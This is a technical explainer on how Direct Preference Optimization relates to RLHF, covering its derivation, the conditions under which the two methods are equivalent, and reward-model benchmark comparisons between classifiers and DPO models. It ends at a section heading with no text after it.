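### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

In RLHF, the policy should earn a high reward while staying near the reference model. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is

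$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over every possible response. Its first part is the policy's average reward. The second part is beta times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only if the two are identical. This part is the penalty that PPO subtracts from each response's score, averaged over all the responses the policy might write.

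Suppose the policy can be any distribution at all. Consider the one that multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

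$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\,\big(\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the reference model's probabilities cancel inside the brackets and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the reward $r$, and any other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

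Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it was hard to use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the Bradley-Terry model never needs $Z(x)$. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta^*_1 - \Delta^*_2)\big)$$

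Here $\Delta^*_i$ is the log-probability of $y_i$ under the optimal policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The formula gives the probability of a human preference using only these two models. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and uses the negative log-likelihood of the observed labels as its loss, so minimising the loss finds the weights that make those labels most probable.

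Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function can be put in the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ by adding a term that depends only on the prompt. This term changes neither the preferences the reward function predicts nor its optimal policy, and it is chosen so that $Z(x)=1$.

### What equivalence needs

The policy from either method is optimal for a true reward only if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model for that reward. If they don't, the two methods can still agree, since both fit the nearest Bradley-Terry probabilities.

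The policy must be able to represent $\pi^*$. The derivation covers any distribution over responses, but a language model can represent only those that some setting of its weights produces. RLHF also requires this to reach $\pi^*$, and its classifier must be able to represent the true reward.

For the two methods to agree, the comparisons must cover the relevant responses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express this in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* as a condition on a graph in which each response to a prompt is a point and each comparison is a line between two points. If the graph is connected, the comparisons determine the whole policy on those responses. If labelers compared only A with B, the DPO loss determines the ratio of A's probability to B's, but not how much probability goes to a third response, C. This makes likelihood displacement possible. A classifier would still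 give C a score, though that score might be wrong.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) gave a counterexample in which an implicit reward is close to the true reward, but its policy is far from the reference model. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) that it is unclear whether DPO training would ever produce that reward.

Finally, training must reach the optimum, and there must be enough labels for their frequencies to match the true probabilities. RLHF must meet this requirement twice, once for the classifier and once for the policy. With unlimited labels, each response in a pair is preferred in some of them, so the DPO loss on that pair is lowest at a finite implicit margin, which equals the true difference in reward. Gopalan and colleagues prove that if the policy can express the true reward, minimising this loss over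 all pairs gives exactly the RLHF policy.

### A two-response example

In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, and beta is 1. A's true reward is 1 and B's is 0, so 73% of labels mark A as chosen.

The optimal policy multiplies A's probability by $e$, which gives 0.54, and leaves B's at 0.8. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B. A's implicit reward is $\log(0.40/0.2)\approx 0.70$ and B's is $\log(0.60/0.8)\approx -0.30$. The difference is 1, the same as between the true rewards, and both implicit rewards are lower than the true ones by $\log Z(x)\approx 0.30$.

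The implicit reward therefore ranks the responses correctly and even gets the margin right, yet the policy still writes B more often than A. This is also the best policy under the RLHF objective, as a comparison with three alternatives confirms:

| Probability of A | RLHF objective (higher is better) | DPO loss with unlimited labels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (reference model) | 0.200 | 0.693 |
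| 0.40 (optimal policy) | 0.295 | 0.582 |
| 0.50 | 0.277 | 0.596 |
| 0.80 | −0.032 | 0.806 |

Moving from 0.40 to 0.50 would increase the penalty by more than the reward. It would also raise the DPO loss, because the larger margin would overstate how often people prefer A. A developer who wants the policy to favour A can lower beta. When beta is below about 0.72, the optimal policy writes A more often than B under both RLHF and DPO.

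### Must the optimal policy prefer the chosen response?

Yang and colleagues argue that equivalence needs a further condition, which this example violates. Let $\delta(\pi) = \log\pi(y_c\mid x) - \log\pi(y_r\mid x)$, which is positive when a policy makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. The formula for the optimal policy implies

$$\delta(\pi^*) = \delta(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

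The optimal policy $\pi^*$ thus prefers the chosen response only if $\delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is greater than minus the reward difference divided by beta. By their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the dataset meets this condition. If any pair fails it, they argue, RLHF settles at $\pi^*$, while DPO keeps raising the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's.

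In the example, $\delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is $\log(0.2/0.8)=-1.39$, which is below −1, so the condition fails. Yet both methods have their optimum at 0.40.

The error is in the "only if" half of the proof. The argument starts from $\pi^*$, makes the chosen response slightly more likely relative to the rejected one, and finds that the DPO loss falls. But it counts only the labels that favour the better response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 27% of the labels in the example favour the other response, and when they are included, $\pi^*$ minimises the loss. The argument also never uses the violated condition, so it would apply equally to a reference model that ranks the pair correctly. In that case it would contradict the other half of the theorem, which states that $\pi^*$ does minimise the DPO loss.

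Other parts of the paper support the simpler view. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whichever response $\pi^*$ prefers, and that RLHF also favours the rejected response when their condition fails. In a later proof, they give DPO's optimum as exactly the value of $\delta(\pi^*)$ above. So with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, the DPO loss is minimised at the RLHF optimum, however the reference model ranks the pair. Their condition determines whether this shared optimum favours the chosen response, and that depends on beta and the reference model.

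With one label per pair, DPO pushes the margin up without limit, as they describe. But this happens whether or not a pair meets their condition, and a sequence classifier's loss has the same weakness.

Their claim is more convincing for finite training. The weight on a pair shrinks as its implicit margin grows, even if the policy still favours the rejected response. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the reference model's log-probability for the chosen response is 50 lower than for the rejected one. When the policy makes the two responses equally likely, the margin is 5 and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007. Training will often stop before that point, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking.

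Yang and colleagues also measured how often their condition fails. With Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reference model and beta at 0.1, it failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a version of UltraFeedback. The reward difference divided by beta averaged only 0.20, while $\delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ had a standard deviation of 47. An average of 0.20 implies a reward difference of 0.02, at which people would choose the better response 50.5% of the time. Real preferences are surely stronger, so the reward model's scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. But $\delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ varies so widely that most of these pairs would still fail on a realistic scale. If it followed a normal distribution, the condition would fail for more than a third of all pairs even with a reward difference of 1. Much of the variation in $\delta(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ presumably comes from differences in length.

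In a second experiment, they worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and then ran DPO on the rest. The resulting policies had length-controlled win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model. Their own method, CPO, which requires a larger margin than DPO does, reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% from the same reference models. A bad reference model evidently handicaps DPO seriously. But the experiment had no RLHF policy, which would have started from the same bad model and been penalised for moving away from it. CPO gains by aiming past the optimum that DPO and RLHF share, so its higher win rates give reason to doubt that this optimum is a good target, but they aren't evidence that DPO fails to reach it.

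### Models that cannot express the optimum

Real language models cannot represent every distribution over responses, so the ideal conditions never hold exactly. According to Gopalan and colleagues, DPO then finds the reward, among those the policy can imply, whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which pairs the labelers saw.

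Their example has three responses with rewards equivalent to 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$, and it gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta=0$, where training starts, all three responses are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes the first response more likely and the second, which has the highest reward, less likely.

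Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third. Most labelers prefer the first, so DPO raises $\theta$, which ends up close to 1 when beta is 1. The best response's probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 1.00 to 0.85. Optimising the same policy against the true rewards would instead move $\theta$ to about −1, raising the best response's probability to 67% and the average reward to 1.42. DPO fails here even with unlimited, correctly generated labels and a reference model that gives all three responses equal probability. A classifier that can score each response separately would recover the true rewards from the rarer comparisons.

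The restriction can also fall on the classifier. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked through the combinations, assuming Bradley-Terry labels, unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They judged each policy by the RLHF objective computed with the true reward:

| | Classifier can express the true reward | Classifier cannot |
|---|---|---|
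| **Policy can express the optimum** | The two methods are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

One small example covers both lopsided cases. Responses A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. Each response has a feature vector, and C's is halfway between A's and B's. A model that is linear in these features cannot score C below both A and B.

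If the policy has this limitation and the classifier does not, DPO leaves the policy at the reference model whatever beta is, because the comparisons of A with B pull the policy toward treating them equally and the comparisons with C cancel out. Under RLHF, the policy can give up one good response to avoid the bad one. With beta at 0.1, always answering A scores 0.89 on the objective, against 0.67 for the reference model. If the classifier has the limitation instead, it learns to give all three responses the same score. RLHF then has no difference in reward to optimise, while DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the true optimum.

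When the reward model and the policy are both limited but can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy. Online DPO, which draws its pairs from the current policy throughout training, can do better than either here. But Shi and colleagues also construct a case where only the policy is limited and online DPO stays as far behind RLHF as ordinary DPO does.

Which of these cases is realistic? Shi and colleagues think the policy is more likely to be the limited one, because it has the harder function to learn. A classifier reads the finished response and only needs to represent its reward. The optimal policy has to choose each token according to where it leads:

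$$\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,e^{q^*(y_t)/\beta}$$

For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the whole response. For an earlier token, it is a kind of average of $q^*$ over the tokens that the reference model might write next:

$$q^*(y_t) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{q^*(y_{t+1})/\beta}$$

A reward that depends on one simple property of the finished text can therefore require a complicated policy. This argument is plausible when the classifier and the policy are the same size, but developers have often used much smaller classifiers, as the InstructGPT researchers did, and a small classifier may be weaker than the policy.

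Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the classifier by training only its output layer and last block. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak and lost when only the classifier was weak. It also lost when both were weak, which they attribute to the classifier being too weak. But when RLHF won, it used the true reward directly, so the result does not show that RLHF would still win with a classifier trained on preference pairs.

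### Limited data

A classifier trained on the same preference pairs as DPO has no information about people's preferences beyond what those pairs contain. If it still scores responses more accurately, and both models could in principle represent the true preferences, it must be learning more from the limited number of labels.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, offer a general reason why it might. They consider a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidate preference models that includes the true one, $p^*$, and pick the candidate that makes $n$ observed labels most probable. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the error of the chosen model $\hat p$ satisfies

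$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_H^2(\hat p,\,p^*)\big] \le \frac{2\log(|\mathcal F|/\epsilon)}{n}$$

Here $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidates, and $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the two preference probabilities are equal and cannot exceed 2. The average is over new pairs from the same source as the training data. With 10,000 labels and $\epsilon=0.05$, the bound is 0.0034 for a million candidates and 0.0061 for a trillion.

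The theorem applies to both sequence classifiers and DPO, so the argument for the classifier's advantage depends on a further claim that DPO has more candidates to choose from. Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier's output layer has only as many weights as the hidden representation has entries, whereas DPO uses the full layer that scores every token in the vocabulary and adds up a term for each token of the response. They support this with an experiment in which DPO could memorise random labels and the classifier could not.

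Counting weights alone gives the argument little support. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden representations of 4,096 entries, the full output layer holds about 2% of the weights. When training adjusts the whole network, the two sets of candidates are therefore almost equally large by this count. The bound is also too loose to be useful at that scale. With 16 bits per weight and 10,000 labels, it is about 15 million, while the quantity it bounds is never more than 2. Because it is only an upper bound, a higher value for DPO does not prove a larger error. Zhang and colleagues present the theorem as a guide to how error scales and limit the comparison to models of the same size.

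Shi and colleagues prove that there is an actual gap, but for a much narrower task. Each response has two tokens, and the reward is linear in $d$ features of the text, only $k$ of which matter for the first token. The best weights for the second token are known in advance, so only the first token's weights have to be estimated. Most of these are zero for a classifier, but a DPO policy also has to account for what is likely to follow the first token, which can make every weight nonzero.

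An estimator that may use only $k$ features then learns the reward with an error of order $k\log d/n$. No estimator of the DPO policy can achieve an error below order $d/n$ once $n$ is at least of order $d^2$. With $d = 1{,}000$ features, of which $k = 50$ matter, and $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ labels, these rates are 0.00035 and 0.001 if we ignore constants.

The classifier's advantage in this theorem depends on how it is trained. Finding the best $k$ features generally means searching an enormous number of combinations. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights, but its guaranteed error is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. In the same example that is 0.019, which is worse than DPO's rate, so the theorem does not establish an advantage for the practical method in the range where the lower limit on DPO applies. Developers do not normally train classifiers with either sparsity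 constraint. The proof does not extend directly to responses of three or more tokens, and the gap disappears in a simpler model where reward and policy are linear in the same features of the whole response. Razin and colleagues' theorems concern responses made of tokens absent from the training data and rest on different assumptions.

The sparse example illustrates how DPO can make a simple reward harder to learn, but it is less useful for estimating the gap in real models. Shi and colleagues also tested ordinary training, without sparse estimators, on a public safety dataset. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, once with DPO and once as a classifier with a one-number output layer. Every model reached at least 85% accuracy on its training pairs. When data was scarce, the classifier scored responses better than DPO did, whether the labels marked the better response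 overall or the safer one.

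## Benchmark scores of released reward models

The theory does not establish which method scores responses better in practice. Benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to collect, since anyone can download a released model and check how often it gives the better of two responses the higher reward. Classifiers usually take the top places on these benchmarks, above DPO models. However, when one group of researchers compared models trained on the same data, the DPO models scored higher.

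### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in March 2024, when no other public benchmark for reward models existed. Its 2,985 pairs of answers fall into four sections. Chat (358 pairs) compares good answers with clearly weaker ones, and Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and subtly wrong answers. In Safety (740), the correct choice is usually a refusal, but some prompts only sound dangerous and deserve an answer. Reasoning (1,431) compares correct code and mathematics with faulty versions. A fifth section, Prior Sets, adds about 17,200 pairs from the test sets of four older preference datasets. It has half the weight of each other section in the final score because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined.

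The researchers tested more than 80 models, with between 400 million and 70 billion parameters. The seven highest-scoring open models were all classifiers of some kind. The table gives a selection, in percent:

| Model | Method | Score | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (Llama 3, 8B) | custom classifier | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
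| FsfairX (Llama 3, 8B) | sequence classifier | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| Starling-RM-34B | sequence classifier | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | sequence classifier | 79.3 | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | DPO | 77.4 | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | DPO | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| SOLAR 10.7B Instruct | DPO | 74.0 | 81.6 | 68.6 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 49.5 |
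| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | DPO | 69.8 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 |

ArmoRM departs from the standard design, as it predicts several qualities of a response separately and then combines them.

The two methods differ most on Prior Sets, where the DPO models among the top 20 scored between 48 and 56%, close to guessing, while the classifiers scored between 71 and 75%. This section accounts for much of the gap between them in the overall ranking. Without Prior Sets, StableLM 2 12B Chat would average 81.0% and overtake RM-Mistral-7B, at 79.8%, but would still trail FsfairX, at 84.7%.

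Some classifiers, such as UltraRM and PairRM, had an unfair advantage on Prior Sets because they had trained on the training portions of the same datasets. The Starling classifiers had not trained on this data, but Starling-RM-34B still reached 71.4%. Lambert and colleagues don't settle why the DPO models did so badly.

On Chat Hard, the order is less clear. The DPO models Qwen1.5 14B Chat and SOLAR both beat FsfairX, mainly because they did well on pairs in which the rejected response is a good answer to a slightly different question. On 134 such pairs, Qwen chose correctly 83.6% of the time and SOLAR 80.6%, against 67.9% for ArmoRM and 31.3% for Starling-RM-34B. The two DPO models were worse at ordinary judgements of quality. On 100 more natural comparisons in the same section, Qwen and SOLAR scored 71% and 75%, while ArmoRM and Starling-RM-34B scored 93% and 91%.

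### Other differences between released models

These scores don't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models also differ in almost everything else. ArmoRM and FsfairX started from Llama 3, and Tülu 2 from the older Llama 2. Zephyr-7B-β, Tülu 2 DPO 7B and a version of Zephyr built on Google's Gemma are similar in size and all finished their training with DPO on UltraFeedback, but they scored 71.8%, 71.7% and 66.4%, a range of 5.4 points. The gap between FsfairX and the best DPO model in the table is only slightly larger, at 6.2 points.

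Small changes in the training data also affect scores. Zephyr α and β differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback, but they scored 74.3% and 61.0% on Safety. Larger Tülu 2 DPO models scored higher, from 71.7% with 7 billion parameters to 76.1% with 70 billion, but the Qwen models showed no such trend.

Developers of classifiers choose data and settings to make the scores accurate, whereas most developers of DPO models want a model that writes well and may never look at its implicit rewards. The usual training recipes differ as a result. Lambert and colleagues note that developers commonly train classifiers for one pass over the data and DPO models for more than one.

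A DPO model's score also depends on whether the benchmark uses the right reference model, which some developers do not document. When Lambert and colleagues deliberately used a similar but wrong reference model, accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing. Qwen1.5 14B Chat scored a strangely low 57.3% on the easy Chat section, and leaving out the reference model raised its accuracy there by 31 points. Qwen's developers said only that they had used DPO, so the benchmark may have used a different reference model from the one they started with. But leaving out the reference model also lowered Qwen's Chat Hard score by 29 points, so a wrong reference model cannot fully explain the results.

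### Newer leaderboards

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so models are less likely to have trained on them. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original.

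Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier, came first with 84.1%, ahead of much larger language models acting as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. None of the 21 top models in the paper's ranking is a DPO model scored by its implicit reward. This fits the older ranking, but it doesn't show how well DPO would have done with the leaders' data and base models, which evidently matter a great deal. An earlier Skywork classifier, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 73.1%, 11 points lower. The V2 classifier built on Qwen3 8B scored 78.4%.

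Malik and colleagues also trained their own classifiers and found that the starting model affects the result even within one model family. More than one pass over the training data can help, they found, although the usual advice is to make only one. A comparison that gives DPO several passes and the classifier one may therefore put the classifier at a disadvantage.

The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) includes a closer match. It tests whether reward models adapt to what a particular user asks for. Language models wrote four responses in clearly different styles to each of 1,097 tasks, and then wrote a prompt for each response that made it the best choice. In one example, the task is to define armed robbery. A terse, formal definition suits a user preparing legal documents, while a long, casual explanation suits someone who has to present the topic to teenagers. Each prompt also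 has two rewordings.

A scorer that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses the same way would get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right, because each response is right for some prompts and wrong for others. The DPO model Tülu 3 8B averaged 55.4%, not far above half, and Zephyr-7B-β reached 54.5%. The best classifier, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 70.0%.

The Tülu 3 classifier is a more informative comparison because it has the same base model as the Tülu 3 DPO model. It averaged 62.7%, 7.3 points more than the DPO model, and led in all four domains, by between 5 points in reasoning and 9 in safety. It also picked the best of the four responses more often (39.3% against 31.1%, where guessing would give 25%). The gap is too large to be due to chance in which tasks the benchmark contains. However, Zhou and Li used both models as released, so they did not control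 for every difference in data and training. The benchmark's prompts and responses are also synthetic, and people might phrase their wishes differently.

A high score on a reward model benchmark doesn't guarantee that training with that model will produce a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with results after RLHF.

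### How RM-Bench separates content from style

In many benchmark pairs, a strong language model wrote the better response and a weak model wrote the worse one. A scorer can then do well by recognising the strong model's style, without checking whether the answer is right. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed the pairs in *RM-Bench* to prevent this. In most of them, GPT-4o wrote both responses, and the rejected one contains a specific error.

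For the chat prompts, GPT-4o inserted a factual mistake into a correct answer, and people then checked both versions. One correct response states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the rejected version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A classifier built on Llama 3 gave the correct sentence a reward of 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its reward to 4.66.

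For mathematics and code, GPT-4o generated several answers to each problem, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect answer. They checked the mathematics against known answers and the code with test programs. Some safety prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, and the rejected response is an unnecessary refusal. The other safety prompts are harmful, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the rejected responses, which comply with the request.

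Each response then comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. In the chat domain, correct responses average 40, 351 and 423 tokens in these styles. Combining the three versions of the chosen response with the three versions of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

- In three easy comparisons, the chosen response has the more elaborate style.
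- In three normal comparisons, both responses have the same style.
- In three hard comparisons, the rejected response has the more elaborate style.

A scorer that ignores content and always prefers the longer, more heavily formatted response gets all the easy comparisons right and all the hard ones wrong, and it can only guess on the normal ones. Its average is 50%, no better than chance. A preference for style therefore doesn't raise the average, which is an advantage over benchmarks in which style and quality are correlated.

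On RM-Bench, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy of nearly 40 released models, 70.1%, but it scored 89.0% on easy comparisons and only 46.6% on hard ones. Only two DPO models were in the top 20, SOLAR with 64.8% and Tülu 2 DPO 13B with 63.8%, though SOLAR had the highest chat score, 78.6%. The RM-Bench ranking looks much like RewardBench's, with classifiers ahead overall and some DPO models strong on subtle errors in chat.

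### Tülu 2.5 models trained on the same datasets

Liu and colleagues also made a fairer comparison using the Tülu 2.5 series, a set of models released for research on preference training. For each of four preference datasets, the series includes a classifier and a DPO model with 13 billion parameters. The datasets are Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF), answers from the StackExchange question sites, the Nectar dataset of ranked responses, and users' choices between chatbots on Chatbot Arena. The reference model was Tülu 2 13B, which had been fine-tuned on example answers but not trained on preferences.

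The researchers scored each DPO model twice, once with its implicit reward and once by the policy's log-probability alone. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Training data | Classifier | DPO with reference model | DPO without reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

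DPO with its reference model outscores the classifiers on all four datasets, by 2.0, 3.0, 4.7 and 5.3 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO models have more potential as reward models than the rankings suggest. Classifiers rank higher on the same benchmark's leaderboard, so the result at least illustrates how much data and base models can distort a ranking.

Liu and colleagues report neither error bars nor repeated training runs with different random seeds, but the size of the benchmark allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty, which is not in their paper. They list 129 chat, 441 safety, 529 mathematics and 228 code prompts, and the average gives each domain equal weight. If each prompt is an independent test, the standard error of an average is about 1.5 points. Elsewhere they give the number of chat prompts as 183, which fits their published percentages better but barely changes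 the estimate. The standard error of the difference between two averages is then about 2 points, or somewhat less because both models score the same prompts. Leads of 2.0 and 3.0 points could therefore easily be due to chance, while leads of 4.7 and 5.3 points probably are not.

This estimate accounts only for the choice of test prompts. Retraining either model with another seed could also change its score by an unknown amount. The four results agree in direction, which strengthens the case for DPO, but they share the same test prompts and 13-billion-parameter model family, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

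The lead is also very uneven. This table shows how many points the DPO model is ahead of the classifier in each domain:

| Training data | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.4 | −3.2 | +1.5 | −0.8 |
| StackExchange | +7.6 | −1.1 | +2.3 | +3.1 |
| Nectar | +10.1 | +4.5 | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | +13.4 | +1.3 | +0.5 | +5.8 |

DPO leads by about 10 points on average in chat and by about 1.5 points in the other three domains together. Most of its overall advantage comes from chat, the smallest domain, which has fewer than 200 prompts, all with factual errors that GPT-4o had inserted. In mathematics and code, all eight models score between 48 and 54%, close to guessing, so the small gaps there are little evidence that either method is better.

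The average safety scores obscure large gaps in opposite directions between DPO models and classifiers. Among the models trained on Chatbot Arena data, the DPO model was right on 90% of the harmless prompts and the classifier on 66%, but on the harmful prompts the DPO model was right on only 35% and the classifier on 47%. The DPO model thus had a stronger preference for answering over refusing.

The comparisons between responses in the same style are the cleanest test of judgement about content. DPO leads there as well, by 1.6 points on HH-RLHF, 2.7 on StackExchange, 8.8 on Nectar and 6.0 on Chatbot Arena. When the styles differ, the pattern depends heavily on the data:

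| Training data | Classifier, easy | Classifier, hard | DPO, easy | DPO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2 | 49.7 | 53.6 | 69.6 |
| StackExchange | 86.7 | 23.7 | 79.5 | 37.2 |
| Nectar | 61.5 | 45.4 | 86.7 | 25.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 87.0 | 15.5 | 82.8 | 29.5 |

On three of the four datasets, the classifier favoured the elaborate style more strongly than the DPO model did. This is surprising, since DPO sums over tokens, which gives it a source of length bias that classifiers lack. The DPO model trained on HH-RLHF even preferred the plainer style. But on Nectar, the DPO model favoured the elaborate style more strongly than the classifier did, so DPO does not reliably protect against a bias toward elaborate style.

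If the Tülu 2.5 developers followed the usual practice, they trained the DPO models for more passes over the data than the classifiers, and part of DPO's lead could also come from this longer training.

One result in the full tables suggests that individual training runs can go badly wrong. A 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2.5 classifier trained on UltraFeedback scored 47.8%, which is worse than guessing, and its 70-billion-parameter counterpart scored 62.8%. The older Tülu 2 DPO 13B, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 63.8%. The 16-point gap between the two 13-billion-parameter models more likely reflects a problem specific to the small classifier than an advantage of DPO. Liu and colleagues noticed that this classifier strongly preferred bare code to code with an explanation. Other classifiers in the series may also be weaker than they could have been.

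RM-Bench gives moderate evidence that DPO can match or beat a classifier trained on the same preference pairs, particularly at spotting factual errors in chat. This evidence does not outweigh the controlled experiments that favour classifiers, but it does show that classifiers do not always score better.

### Does the reference model explain DPO's lead?

Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO's advantage comes from the reference model. In their results, the DPO models lose between 6 and 14 points without it and fall below the classifiers on all four datasets.

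The drop is real, but it has a simpler explanation. Raw probability is the wrong measure of what DPO has learned, because the DPO loss contains only the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. A response's raw log-probability also includes its log-probability under the reference model, which depends strongly on length. In the worked example, including this term reversed the ranking.

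On RM-Bench, length can have a very large effect on scoring without the reference model. If the reference model gives each token an average log-probability of −0.7, a 40-token response has a log-probability of −28 and a 351-token response about −246. With a beta of 0.1, the longer response would need an implicit reward margin of nearly 22 to make up the difference. A scorer without the reference model would therefore almost always pick the shorter response when the lengths differ this much. It would get the hard comparisons right and the easy ones wrong, so its average would be near 50% whatever it had learned about content. The four scores without the reference model, between 44.6 and 54.4%, are about what such a scorer would get.

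Lambert and colleagues found a similar loss on RewardBench. Without their reference models, the average scores of 14 DPO models fell by between 4.5 and 18.0 points. The drop was largest in Safety, where one model lost 49 points, and smallest in Reasoning, where most models held steady or improved. Many of the Reasoning pairs contrast correct code with a version that differs by only one or two tokens. A language model presumably assigns the buggy version a lower probability even without preference training, so the reference model would already favour the correct code.

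These experiments confirm that a DPO model needs its own reference model to score well. The reference model removes the general likelihood of the text from the score, a correction that a classifier doesn't need because its score never contains that likelihood. DPO would need this correction whether it was better or worse than a classifier, so the need is not evidence that DPO has extra information about quality.

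A better test leaves the reference model out of training as well, so that the model learns to rank responses by raw log-probability. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models this way because they suspected that the reference model's log-probability might be distorting the implicit reward, making DPO less accurate than classifiers in their experiments. Classifiers were still more accurate without the reference model, so it was not the cause of the gap.

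Razin and colleagues' result counts against the idea that the reference model decides which method scores better. It does not directly refute Liu and colleagues, because it comes from different models and test sets, on which DPO was already behind. Nobody has yet shown what causes the four Tülu models' lead in chat on RM-Bench. To test the reference-model explanation, someone would have to retrain those models without a reference model and see whether the lead disappears.

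## Experiments that train both from the same model and data

Three groups of researchers each trained a classifier and a DPO model from the same language model on the same preference pairs, which removed most of the differences that complicate comparisons between released models. They then compared the two models' accuracy on pairs that neither had seen. The classifiers were more accurate in most comparisons, usually by a few percentage points and sometimes by far more. But their results conflict on whether the methods differ on data similar to the training data, and on which is better on maths and code.

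### Three designs

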